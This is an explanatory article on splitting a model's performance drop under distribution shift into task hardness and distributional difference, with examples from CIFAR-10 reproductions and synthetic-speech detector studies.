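# Splitting a generalisation gap into task hardness and distributional difference

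## What a performance gap is and why its cause is unclear

In machine learning, a performance gap is the difference between a model's score on data like its training data and its score on data from somewhere else. The second score is usually lower. For example, an image classifier loses accuracy on a new collection of photographs, and a detector of synthetic speech misses speech from generators that were not represented in its training data. The new data may be harder, so that any model would do worse on it, or it may only be different, so that a model with the right training data would do fine. Several methods divide the drop between these two causes, but they do not always agree, partly because "harder" has more than one meaning.

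### Training, testing and the two scores

A developer collects examples, each pairing an input x (such as an image, a sentence or an audio clip) with a label y, the correct answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. A large network can achieve this by memorising the examples, so the developer keeps some examples out of training and scores the model on this held-out test set.

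The formal version assumes a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), from which both the training and the test examples come. For a classifier f, the quantity of interest is the population loss, the chance of an error on a fresh draw from D:

$$L_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(x)\neq y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute a classifier's error rate over the whole distribution, because nobody has the whole distribution. The error rate on a test set is an estimate of it, and the sampling error shrinks as the test set grows. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that gets 90% of 2,000 test images right, for which the 95% confidence interval on accuracy is 88.6% to 91.3%.

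All of this supposes one distribution. A shift involves two, the source S that supplied the training data and the target T on which someone now tests the model. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define a domain as a joint distribution over inputs and labels, and a domain shift as any difference between the joint distributions of source and target. An arrow from training data to test data gives a compact notation. S→T is the score of a model trained on S and tested on held-out data from T. S→S and T→T are in-domain scores, S→T is the cross-domain score, and

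$$\text{performance gap} = (S\to S) - (S\to T)$$

A positive gap means that the model does worse on the target. For metrics where lower is better, the subtraction must be reversed to keep this meaning. One such metric is the equal error rate (EER), a detector's error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. *Harder or Different?* (Müller, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports EERs but gives its formula in the order above, even though the positive gaps in its tables are increases in error.

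A thought experiment by Calderon and colleagues shows why nobody can tell the cause of a performance gap from its size. A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, a gap of 15 points each time. Suppose the same kind of model scores 80 on B when trained on B, but only 70 on C when trained on C. The original model is then 5 points worse on B than the model trained there. On C it is 5 points better than the model trained on C, so it is hard to count its drop from 90 to 75 as a fault of the model.

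### Two ways the data can change

A joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) describes which inputs occur and p(y | x) describes how labels depend on inputs. Either factor can change.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) alone. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to recognise land use from satellite pictures of the early 2000s, which may perform worse on newer architecture. Newer housing estates look different from above but still have the same label.

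Conditional shift is a change in p(y | x), which much of the literature calls concept shift or concept drift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with soft drinks, because the same drink has different names in different parts of the United States. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme case, a two-class task in which the label probabilities swap. The inputs stay the same, but a model that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time.

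According to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), almost all real distribution shifts are an unknown mixture of changes in the inputs, in the relation between input and label, and in how common each label is.

The distinction between covariate shift and conditional shift does not match the distinction between "harder" and "different", because covariate shift can involve either hardness or difference. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which concerns credit-risk models, points out that a model can lose accuracy under covariate shift because the population has moved into a region that the training data barely covered. The relation between input and label is unchanged, and more data from that region might well close the gap. But covariate shift can also move inputs towards cases where the correct label is unclear,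 such as blurred photographs, and then every model loses accuracy.

Measuring the shift itself does not settle the matter either. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) splits a shift exactly into a covariate part and a concept part:

$$\text{shift} = I(R;D) + I(Y;D\mid R)$$

Here I is mutual information, R the model's internal representation of the input, Y the label and D the domain. The first term is how much R reveals about which domain an example came from, and the second is how much the label adds to that. This divides the change in the data rather than the drop in the score. The two can differ, because a distribution can shift a lot in features that have no effect on the model's output. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, start from this distinction, since teams that run deployed models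 often have no fresh labels and monitor the inputs instead. *ShapShift* (2026) likewise separates methods that explain shifts in data from methods that explain how those shifts affect a particular model, and calls the whole problem historically under-explored.

### An older gap with the same name

In an older sense, "generalisation gap" means the difference between a model's score on its training examples and its score on test examples from the *same* distribution. Recht and colleagues call this training-set overfitting, and note that the deep networks in their experiments usually reach 100% accuracy on the training set. A network with 100% training accuracy and 93% test accuracy has a gap of 7 points in this sense, without any change in distribution.

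The newer sense compares losses on two distributions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) defines the generalisation gap as the expected loss on one distribution minus the expected loss on another, without using a training score. Both senses are in current use. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) bounds the change in loss when one model replaces another, with a bound that includes two generalisation gaps and a separate penalty for covariate shift.

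"Performance gap" avoids the confusion. Both of its scores come from held-out data, so memorised training examples inflate neither of them.

### Three sources of a drop on a new test set

A lower score on a fresh test set has more than two possible causes. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as faithfully as they could, and every model they tried lost accuracy. Their 2018 paper covers CIFAR-10. The sequel, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), adds ImageNet and expresses the drop as a sum of three terms.

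Let L_old and L_new be a model's error rates on the old and the new test set, and L_S and L_T its population losses on the distributions behind them. Then

$$L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_T - L_S)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{new}} - L_T)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

This holds for any numbers at all, because L_S and L_T each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. (The original subtracts in the other order, so a drop comes out negative. It also labels the last term "generalization gap", which makes a third use of the phrase.)

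The adaptivity gap comes from reusing a test set. Researchers tune their models against the same benchmark for years and keep what scores well, so the published error can be lower than the error on fresh data from the same source. The distribution gap is the change in this model's error caused by moving from S to T. The sampling error comes from the random selection of examples in the new test set.

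Suppose a network has 7% error on the old test set and 15% on the new one, roughly what common architectures showed on CIFAR-10. With hypothetical population losses of 7.5% on the source and 14.6% on the target, the gap of 8 percentage points would split into 0.5 for adaptivity, 7.1 for distribution and 0.4 for sampling. In practice, only the two test errors are observable, so the identity can't be used to split the gap without outside evidence.

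Such evidence exists for two of the terms. With 10,000 images in the new ImageNet test set, the 95% confidence interval is at most about ±1 point, and even the 99.99% interval is about ±2, far too small to explain drops of 11 to 14 points. Adaptivity is harder to assess because it can't be separated from the distribution gap for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models should gain little on the new images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. They concede that overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount would leave this pattern intact. Their leading hypothesis is still the distribution gap, which seems to be the right reading of the evidence.

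The identity applies to text as well as images. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) uses it on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with new test sets from several distributions.

### What the middle term leaves mixed

The distribution gap compares one model's error on two distributions. It does not measure how any other model would do on the target, so it cannot show whether the target is harder or merely different. Recht and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their 2019 paper that if the new collection process systematically picked harder kinds of image more often, the effect would appear in the distribution gap.

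Recht and colleagues' 2018 paper illustrates this with a toy model. The data consists of an easy group, on which a classifier has accuracy a₀, and a hard group, on which its error rate is κ times larger, so its accuracy there is 1 − κ(1 − a₀). The old and new test sets contain these groups in different proportions. If a₀ = 97% and κ = 5, the error rates are 3% on the easy group and 15% on the hard group. An old test set with 80% easy images then yields an error of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4%, and a new one with 40% easy images yields 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 15 = 10.2%. The larger share of hard images accounts for the entire 4.8-point gap.

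In a second case, the old mixture stays the same, but a tenth of the new test set is pictures in a style that the training data lacked, and the model gets 53.4% of those wrong. The new error is 0.9 × 5.4 + 0.1 × 53.4, which is again 10.2%, so the distribution gap is 4.8 points in both cases. A few thousand training pictures in the missing style might remove the gap in the second case, while extra pictures might do nothing in the first. Even that is uncertain, because the toy model takes κ as given, and the hard group could be hard only because the training set held few examples of it.

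Recht and colleagues ran two checks for a difference in distribution between the old and new CIFAR-10 images. They added about 1,000 of the new images to the training set and retrained one network, which raised its accuracy on the remaining new images from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. They also trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results are evidence against a large, learnable difference, but neither is decisive. The added images were few compared with the 50,000 already in the training set, and Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have been unable to learn the modified distribution.

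### Harder or different, and what "hard" means

Müller and colleagues describe two competing explanations for the performance gap in detectors of synthetic speech. Newer speech generators may leave fewer audible artefacts, which would make their output harder for any detector to catch. Alternatively, each generator may leave its own artefacts, so a detector trained on one generator will have learned the wrong cues for the next.

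The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If the target is harder, more data from it may help little, and the remaining options are a stronger model, better inputs or lower expectations. If the target is different, the right data can recover much of the lost performance, while a bigger model trained on the old data may not. Müller and colleagues argue that their field has mostly been building bigger detectors, which might address hardness but not difference. The right data also varies from shift to shift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), a theoretical paper, shows that shifts that look alike can require different data: none from the target in one case, unlabelled target examples in another, and labelled ones in a third. Some shifts need no retraining. Leest and colleagues point out that the same change in the inputs can come from a changed population or from a fault in the data preparation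 pipeline, which a team can repair.

All of this leans on the word "hard", which authors use in at least four ways:

- Hard for this model, meaning that it makes more errors. In this sense unfamiliar examples are hard too, and the contrast with "different" starts to dissolve.
- Hard for any model of its kind, meaning that the same architecture still does poorly after training on the target. The verdict then depends on which architecture, and on how much target data it gets.
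- Hard for people. Recht and colleagues had nine graduate students label the CIFAR-10 images that the most models got wrong, about 5% of each test set. The students did no worse on the new images than on the old, by an average of 0.8 points in the new set's favour. Recht and colleagues call the study preliminary, but it suggests that whatever made the new images harder for the networks did not make them harder for humans.
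- Impossible from the input, because the information is not there. Müller and colleagues created something close to this on purpose by cutting speech clips from eight seconds to a quarter of a second. No amount of training restores the missing audio.

Each method of splitting the gap uses one of these meanings, often implicitly. Retraining on the target uses the second. Reweighting uses the first, because it compares a single model's errors across different regions of the input space. Test sets matched on how readily human annotators recognise an image use the third. No method measures the fourth directly, but a good T→T score puts a limit on it, since any example a retrained model gets right on held-out target data cannot have been impossible.

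## Retraining on the target: the two-part identity

Training a kind of model on a target is a direct test of whether the target is hard for that kind of model. Suppose an image classifier trained on old photographs gets 80% of new ones right. If the same architecture trained on new photographs also gets 80%, better-matched training data would not have helped. If it gets 93%, the training data was most of the problem. Splitting the performance gap this way takes only one more score, T→T, the retrained model's score on held-out target data.

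### Derivation

Subtracting T→T from the performance gap and adding it back changes nothing:

$$(S\to S)-(S\to T) = (S\to S)-(T\to T)+(T\to T)-(S\to T)$$

Grouping the terms in pairs gives the identity:

$$\underbrace{(S\to S)-(S\to T)}_{\text{performance gap}} = \underbrace{(S\to S)-(T\to T)}_{\text{hardness gap}} + \underbrace{(T\to T)-(S\to T)}_{\text{difference gap}}$$

The hardness gap is how much worse the architecture does on the target than on the source when it is trained and tested on the same distribution each time. The difference gap is how much worse the source-trained model does on the target than a model trained on the target. These names come from Müller and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues have the same equation, but call the performance gap the source drop, the hardness gap the in-domain difference and the difference gap the target drop. For an error rate, the order of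 all three subtractions is reversed.

Writing the identity in population losses makes it easier to see which model meets which data. Let f_S be the model trained on the source and f_T the model trained on the target. Then

$$L_T(f_S)-L_S(f_S) = \big[L_T(f_T)-L_S(f_S)\big] + \big[L_T(f_S)-L_T(f_T)\big]$$

The left side is the distribution gap of Recht and colleagues, which they did not split into parts. In the last bracket, both models are tested on the same data and only their training differs, so the difference gap is a controlled comparison. In the hardness gap, the model and the test data change together, so that comparison is not controlled.

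### The same 15 points, split two ways

Calderon and colleagues' thought experiment includes all the scores needed to split the two 15-point drops from domain A to B and from A to C. They also consider the reverse shift, from C to A, in which the model trained on C scores 85 on A.

| Shift | S→S | S→T | T→T | Performance gap | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
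| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | −20 | 5 |

Retraining on B would recover only 5 points, and the retrained model would still score 10 points below the first model's score on A. Retraining on C would lower the score on C by 5 points.

The difference gap can be negative in practice. If f_T had the lowest possible loss on T of any model with its architecture, f_S, which has the same architecture, could not beat it, and the gap could not be negative. But real training uses a limited number of examples and an imperfect search for good parameters, so f_T may not reach that minimum. The source may also have cleaner labels or more varied examples than the target, and f_S can then do better on T than f_T.

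The model trained on A scores 75 on C, so this architecture can do better on C than the 70 it reached after training on C. Measured against the same score of 90 on A, at most 15 of the 20 points of hardness for C can come from C being harder for the architecture. The other 5 arise because the retrained model scored below what the architecture can reach.

A negative hardness gap means that the target is easier than the source for models trained on each. In the shift from C to A the score rises by 15 points, so a team watching the score alone would see no problem. A model trained on A would have scored 5 points more. Even a performance gap of exactly zero can hide a loss: with S→S at 80, S→T at 80 and T→T at 90, an easier target conceals 10 points of difference. (The signs of the source drop and the target drop can combine in four ways, and Calderon and colleagues name a scenario for each.)

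It is also better to report the parts in points than as percentages of the gap, because percentages are confusing when one part is negative. For the shift from A to C, hardness would account for 133% of the gap and difference for −33%.

### What the comparison needs

The two-part identity is hard to apply because it requires labelled training data from the target. Measuring S→T takes only a target test set, but T→T needs thousands more labelled examples for training. Calderon and colleagues call the target drop the more theoretical of their two measures for this reason, and note that most benchmarks offer only a test split for their target domains. In their own benchmark, they gave every domain within a task the same amount of labelled data, so that each could serve as source or target. For example, each domain has 10,000 training examples for sentiment analysis and 50,000 for natural language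 inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

A team with this much target data could just deploy the retrained model. The split is therefore mostly a research tool, and it is little help to someone whose deployed model has failed on unlabelled data.

The procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the labelled source data at random into training, validation and test sets. Do the same for the target, with training sets of equal size, and remove near-duplicates that would put the same example in both a training and a test set.
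2. Fix the architecture, the starting parameters (including any pretraining) and the tuning procedure, with the same number of settings to try on each side.
3. Train one model on the source and tune it on the source validation set. Target labels must not influence it, or S→T will come out too high.
4. Train a second model on the target in the same way, and tune it on the target validation set.
5. Score the first model on both test sets, for S→S and S→T, and the second on the target test set, for T→T.
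6. Subtract, then repeat the training with several random seeds and report how much each part varies. Müller and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation over five trials.

The random division in the first step matters because some published datasets come with an official test set that deliberately contains things absent from the training set. A score on such a test set is partly a cross-domain score, so using it as S→S would make the source look harder than it is. ASVspoof 2019, a collection of real and synthetic speech, has an evaluation part that includes speech from generators absent from the training part. Müller and colleagues therefore pooled the whole collection and divided it again, 80% for training and 20% for testing.

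Equal tuning matters because T→T appears in both parts with opposite signs. If the measured T→T is too low by some amount ε, the hardness gap comes out too large by ε and the difference gap too small by ε:

$$(S\to S)-(T\to T-\varepsilon) = \text{hardness gap}+\varepsilon, \qquad (T\to T-\varepsilon)-(S\to T) = \text{difference gap}-\varepsilon$$

A poorly tuned target model makes the target look harder than it is. Suppose a more thorough search for training settings had raised the score on B from 80 to 84. The split for A to B would then have been 6 points of hardness and 9 of difference, instead of 10 and 5. The performance gap would still have been 15, so the total can't reveal the error.

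### CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction large enough to train on

The question "harder or different" comes from image classification. Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set as CIFAR-10.1, suggested that models lost accuracy because they could not generalise to slightly "harder" images than the originals. Training a model on the new images alone would have been a natural test, but CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images. The closest they came was adding about half of the new images to the original 50,000 training images, which barely changed the result.

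Lu, Nott and colleagues released *CIFAR 10.2*, a second reproduction with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images, which is enough to train a classifier on the new distribution and measure T→T. They prepared it for *Harder or Different? A Closer Look at Distribution Shift in Dataset Reproduction* (2020), whose main title Müller and colleagues later reused for speech. The paper was a poster at ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)*, which, according to its *Call for Papers*, would have no official proceedings.

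The design keeps the shift small. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how well accuracy on one distribution predicts accuracy on another, Lu and colleagues closely followed the original process for making CIFAR-10. They drew their images from the same larger collection, Tiny Images, but used different annotators from CIFAR-10.1. The change was in how human annotators filtered the images. Other datasets modelled on CIFAR-10 differ from it more. CINIC-10 adds images from a different source, ImageNet, and STL-10 has a monkey class in place of CIFAR-10's frog class. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 cannot predict "monkey", so retraining on STL-10 would produce a difference gap that partly reflects the change in categories.

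Müller and colleagues report an average accuracy gap of about 15 points on CIFAR-10.2, of which 10 are due to task hardness and 5 to distributional difference. For example, a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would get about 80% on CIFAR-10.2, and the same architecture retrained on CIFAR-10.2 would get about 85%. On this reading, most of the gap comes from the new images being harder, as Recht and colleagues had suspected of theirs, and a third comes from training on CIFAR-10 instead of CIFAR-10.2.

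These numbers are a second-hand summary in round figures, and the 15 points depend on the models in the average. *Deephys* (2023), which studies what individual neurons in image classifiers respond to, reports a drop of 10% on CIFAR-10.2. On the older CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues found drops from 3% to 15% across the models they tried. The figures of 10 and 15 are therefore compatible, but neither is a fixed property of the dataset. Both are also subject to sampling error. For an accuracy near 85%, a test set of 2,000 images gives a 95% margin of about 1.6 points either way. Averaging over many models does not shrink this by much, because they are all tested on the same images.

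The size of the training sets could matter more. CIFAR-10 has five times as many training images as CIFAR-10.2, and a classifier with fewer images usually does worse, whatever the images are like. If the source model has all 50,000 and the target model only 10,000, T→T comes out low and hardness takes the blame. The obvious control is to train the source model on a random 10,000 of its images. Some invented accuracies show how much this can change:

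| CIFAR-10 training images | S→S | S→T | T→T | Performance gap | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 95 | 80 | 78 | 15 | 17 | −2 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 72 | 78 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

In the first row, the whole gap seems to come from the target being harder. In the second, where both models have the same number of training images, distributional difference accounts for more than a third of the gap, though the gap's total size hardly changes. Matching the training set sizes has a drawback, because the second row describes a weaker source model than anyone would use. But a comparison with unequal training sets mixes the effect of the amount of data with the effect of its origin.

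Müller and colleagues do not say how many CIFAR-10 images they trained on to get the 10 + 5 split. If they used all 50,000, some of the 10 points attributed to hardness come from CIFAR-10.2's smaller training set, and distributional difference accounts for more than 5 points. The split suggests that the gap arises mostly because CIFAR-10.2 is harder for standard image classifiers, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

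### Why the two parts are not yet causes

The identity adds up whatever number replaces T→T, so the fact that it adds up is not evidence that the split is right. With 50 in the middle, for example, the gap from A to B becomes (90 − 50) + (50 − 75) = 40 − 25 = 15, as before. The split is meaningful only to the extent that T→T reflects the difficulty of the target.

The hardness gap and the difference gap can both be large, because S→S, T→T and S→T are three separate measurements. Scores of 95, 75 and 55, for example, give a hardness gap of 20 and a difference gap of 20. Müller and colleagues write that if the difference gap is large, the hardness gap "must be small", but their own results include a counterexample. When a detector was tested on very short speech clips, its error rate rose by 23.1 points, 11.8 of them from hardness and 11.2 from difference. The two parts do trade off when the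 performance gap is fixed, because they must sum to the same total. But nobody knows that total before measuring it, and a shift can easily make data both harder and unfamiliar.

The difference gap comes closer to a causal quantity. It is the effect of replacing the source training set with a target training set of the same size and training again. But it doesn't show what about the new training set helped. In the two-class task with swapped labels, a retrained model would get 95% again instead of 5%, so hardness accounts for 0 points of the gap and difference for 90. Difference also accounts for the whole gap if the target is full of pictures in a style that the source lacked and retraining restores the original score. The identity doesn't distinguish these cases, though the first is a conditional shift that reversing the model's answers would fix and the second is a covariate shift that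 calls for new pictures.

The hardness gap is whatever remains after retraining, so it corresponds to no single intervention and can have several causes, including wrong labels. *Deephys* found that neurons responded to almost the same features, such as dogs and planes, in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, so a network had little new to learn from the images. It also examined which categories the network confused and found many mislabelled and difficult images in CIFAR-10.2 compared with CIFAR-10. Only the difficult images are hardness in the ordinary sense, because a model that correctly recognises the object in a mislabelled image is still marked wrong.

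Label errors in the target test set can make the target task look harder than it is. Suppose that with perfect labels S→S is 95, T→T is 90 and S→T is 85, so the 10-point gap splits into 5 points of hardness and 5 of distributional difference. If 5% of the target test images are then mislabelled at random, and we assume for simplicity that the models' predictions never match the wrong labels, both target scores shrink by a factor of 0.95, to 85.5 and 80.75. The gap grows to 14.25 points, split into 9.5 of apparent hardness and 4.75 of distributional difference. Label errors account for 4.5 points of the apparent hardness, or almost half. These inputs are hypothetical, but the resulting split is close to the 10 + 5 of CIFAR-10.2, so that split alone can't rule out label errors as an explanation.

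Random label errors in the target mostly widen the hardness gap, but consistent ones mostly widen the difference gap. If annotators labelled every pickup truck in the target as a car, for example, the retrained model would learn that convention and score well on the target, while the source-trained model would not.

The hardness gap can also reflect a shortage of data. Training sets of equal size make the comparison fair, but either may still be too small, and one domain may need more examples because its inputs are more varied. One check is to train on source and target together. If training on B alone gave a score of 80 on B, and training on A and B together gave 88, then 8 of the 10 points of hardness did not come from a limit of the architecture.

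Calderon and colleagues write that the in-domain difference "is not a by-product of the domain shift itself". This makes sense if they mean that a model shouldn't be blamed for doing worse on a target where every comparable model does worse. But the shift can still cause the difference. If a camera's lens gets dirty and its pictures blur, a classifier loses accuracy, and most of the loss may be hardness because retraining on blurred pictures recovers little. The shift still caused that loss, since cleaning the lens would undo it.

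## Results for detectors: synthetic speech and language-model probes

A full set of results for the two-part identity has been published for synthetic-speech detectors. A detector scores how likely an audio clip is to be genuine, and researchers usually judge it by its equal error rate (EER). Müller and colleagues trained four detectors on one dataset and split the performance gap into hardness and difference for four shifts. They concluded that newer deepfakes are mostly different and hardly any harder, so bigger models may not help. The claim about hardness depends heavily on how they divided their data, and the claim about bigger models does not follow from how the gap splits.

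### Four detectors and four shifts

All four detectors learned from ASVspoof 2019 LA, whose fakes come from text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. (The field calls each such system an "attack".) LCNN and RawNet2 are the smaller detectors. SSL W2V2 and WhisperDF build on large networks that had already learned general features of speech from other recordings. The targets were:

- Cut audio, which is the same dataset with each clip cut at random from eight seconds to a quarter of a second.
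- ASVspoof 2021 LA, which has the same attacks as the source, but in audio that had passed through real telephone and internet-call systems.
- ASVspoof 2021 DF, which has fakes from the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020, some of them with lossy compression.
- In-the-Wild, which has 20.8 hours of genuine and 17.2 hours of fake speech by 58 politicians and other public figures, collected from social networks and video platforms.

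Because a lower EER is better, the identity needs its subtractions in this order:

$$\underbrace{(S\to T)-(S\to S)}_{\text{performance gap}} = \underbrace{(T\to T)-(S\to S)}_{\text{hardness gap}} + \underbrace{(S\to T)-(T\to T)}_{\text{difference gap}}$$

The signs in Müller and colleagues' tables fit this order, although their printed formula reverses it. The table below gives each performance gap in percentage points of EER, with its split into hardness plus difference in brackets. Some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

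| Detector | Cut audio | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 17.7 (13.4 + 4.2) | 20.5 (7.2 + 13.4) | 26.6 (1.7 + 25.0) | 78.2 (−1.5 + 79.7) |
| RawNet2 | 33.4 (30.4 + 3.0) | 15.3 (−0.6 + 15.9) | 18.1 (−2.2 + 20.3) | 40.6 (−6.4 + 47.0) |
| SSL W2V2 | 23.1 (11.8 + 11.2) | 11.8 (0.6 + 11.2) | 14.2 (0.1 + 14.0) | 30.3 (0.1 + 30.2) |
| WhisperDF | 25.1 (8.4 + 16.6) | 10.7 (0.8 + 9.9) | 15.2 (0.1 + 15.1) | 31.4 (−0.5 + 31.9) |

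On the three unfamiliar datasets, distributional difference accounts for almost all of the gap. This surprised Müller and colleagues in the case of 2021 LA, because they had expected telephone lines and compression to make detection harder. Only LCNN shows a clear hardness gap on that dataset, 7.2 points with a standard deviation of 3. This is also a second case in which both the hardness and difference gaps are sizeable, which contradicts their statement that a large difference gap forces a small hardness gap.

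Some numbers in the table are unreliable. RawNet2's hardness gap on In-the-Wild has a standard deviation of 7 points, so its value of −6.4 is hard to distinguish from zero. LCNN's gap of 78.2 implies an error rate above 50%, which is worse than guessing. But the overall pattern doesn't depend on either number. It contrasts with the 10 points of hardness and 5 points of difference that the same authors quote for images in CIFAR-10.2.

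### Cut audio as a check on the method

Nobody knows the right split in advance for the three unfamiliar datasets, but the cause of the drop on cut audio is known because the experimenters created it. They removed about 97% of the sound from each clip and kept the attacks, speakers and recording conditions the same. If the method works, it should attribute most of this drop to hardness.

Task hardness accounts for most of the generalisation gap in the two smaller detectors, 91% for RawNet2 and 76% for LCNN. It accounts for only about half of the gap for SSL W2V2 and a third for WhisperDF.

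The experimental set-up probably explains this result. SSL W2V2 and WhisperDF need a minimum length of audio, so Müller and colleagues repeated each quarter-second fragment until it was long enough. Sounds that loop four times a second were new to a detector trained on ordinary speech, but a retrained detector had been trained only on such sounds. The experiment therefore added a distributional difference as well as making the task harder. Even without the loops, a detector trained on eight-second clips may have come to rely on slow cues such as rhythm, which a fragment doesn't contain. A detector trained on fragments would have had to find other cues.

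The cut-audio results also show that hardness depends heavily on the architecture. On the same quarter-second fragments, the hardness gap was 30.4 points for RawNet2 and 8.4 for WhisperDF. Since both models had the same information, roughly 22 of RawNet2's points must come from its limited ability to learn from such short clips rather than from missing information, unless it was already much better than WhisperDF on the full clips. That is unlikely, because RawNet2's hardness gap on In-the-Wild was −6.4 and an EER cannot be negative, so its S→S averaged at least 6.4% in that experiment.

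So the method partly passes the check. It detects hardness when it is present, but a shift that seems to the experimenter to be purely one of hardness can also involve a large distributional difference for a particular model.

### Why the hardness gap almost vanished

Müller and colleagues split each dataset 80/20 and don't mention grouping the files by attack or speaker. If they split the files at random, nearly every attack in a test set also occurred in the matching training set, and most speakers probably did too.

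The hardness gap, (T→T) − (S→S), cannot exceed T→T, because S→S cannot be below zero. If T→T is only 1% because the detector was trained on the same attacks, the hardness gap is at most 1 point, however often the target's fakes would fool a detector that was not trained on them. The published tables give only the gaps, not the three scores, so they don't show how low T→T was. For SSL W2V2, however, the hardness gaps on 2021 DF and In-the-Wild are both 0.1 with a standard deviation that rounds to zero, as one would expect if both in-domain error rates were tiny.

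There is good evidence that familiar attacks have this effect. The official split of ASVspoof 2019 has six attacks in its training and development parts and, according to *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (2026), thirteen others in its evaluation part. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on the training part, with silence trimmed from the clips. EERs ranged from 0.3% to 8.8% on the development part, which has the familiar attacks, and from 25% to 29% on the evaluation part, which has unfamiliar ones. An "in-domain" score for this dataset can therefore differ by around 20 percentage points depending on which attacks the test set contains.

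The way data are divided into training and test sets could change the measured hardness gap. Suppose the fakes in the target are subtler than those in the source. If no attack appears in both training and testing, the S→S error is 26% and the T→T error is 35%, so the hardness gap is 9 points. If the data are divided at random, both errors fall to 1% and the gap is 0, even though the fakes are the same.

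Shared speakers seem to matter much less. *SpeechFake* (2025) reports a test of a detector trained on 100 real and 10 fake speakers. The EER was 0.01% when only the real speakers were new and 0.64% when only the fake speakers were new. This effect is small, but the test used one speech generator, and in material such as In-the-Wild, a shared speaker may also mean a shared microphone or room.

Unequal amounts of training data may also have distorted the results. *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists about 110 hours of audio for ASVspoof 2019 LA and 508 hours for 2021 DF. A detector retrained on 80% of 2021 DF therefore had far more data than its counterpart, which could have lowered T→T and hidden some hardness. But In-the-Wild has only 38 hours and shows no hardness either, so the amount of data can't explain the whole pattern.

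The random division has the advantage of keeping unfamiliar attacks out of the in-domain score. It also doesn't always force the hardness gap to zero, since it produced a hardness gap of 8 to 30 points for cut audio. But it hides any hardness that disappears once a detector has been trained on examples from the same generator, and the identity defines that hardness as distributional difference.

The result therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's wording suggests. Given examples from the target's own generators, these detectors separate its fakes from its genuine clips about as well as they do on the source. The result does not show whether a new generator's fakes are harder to catch for a detector trained only on other generators from the same collection. Measuring that would require using different attacks for training and testing within both datasets. Some newer benchmarks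 already separate attacks this way. *AffectDF* (2026), for example, has five attacks in its training set, two in its development set and fourteen others in its test set, with no speakers in common. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) keeps the 80/20 proportion but separates speakers.

### Silence and other shortcuts

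A low T→T doesn't prove that a detector has found traces of synthesis either. In ASVspoof 2019, genuine clips tend to begin and end with longer silences than fakes. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues gave a small network only the length of each clip's leading silence, and it reached an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation part, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trimmed the silence, the EER of RawNet2 rose from 3.6% to 15.5%.

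One of their other experiments contains all the scores for a split, with the original clips as source and trimmed clips as target. A network of the LSTM type had an EER of 7.4% when it trained and tested on the original clips, and 35.3% when it trained on them but was up against trimmed clips in testing. A version that trained and tested on trimmed clips had 27.3%. The performance gap is thus 28.0 points:

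$$35.3-7.4 \approx \underbrace{(27.3-7.4)}_{\text{hardness: } 19.9} + \underbrace{(35.3-27.3)}_{\text{difference: } 8.0}$$

This calculation is rough because the scores come from separate runs and the evaluation part contains unfamiliar attacks. Still, 20 points of "hardness" come from deleting silence, although the fakes became no more convincing. The source was too easy, and trimming removed a clue that had little to do with speech synthesis.

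If each dataset has its own shortcut, the error falls in the difference part instead of the hardness part. Suppose a detector can identify fakes by silence in the source dataset and by background hiss in the target. Both in-domain scores are then excellent, S→T is poor, and almost the whole gap counts as difference. Retraining on the target would improve the score there but produce another detector that fails on other datasets.

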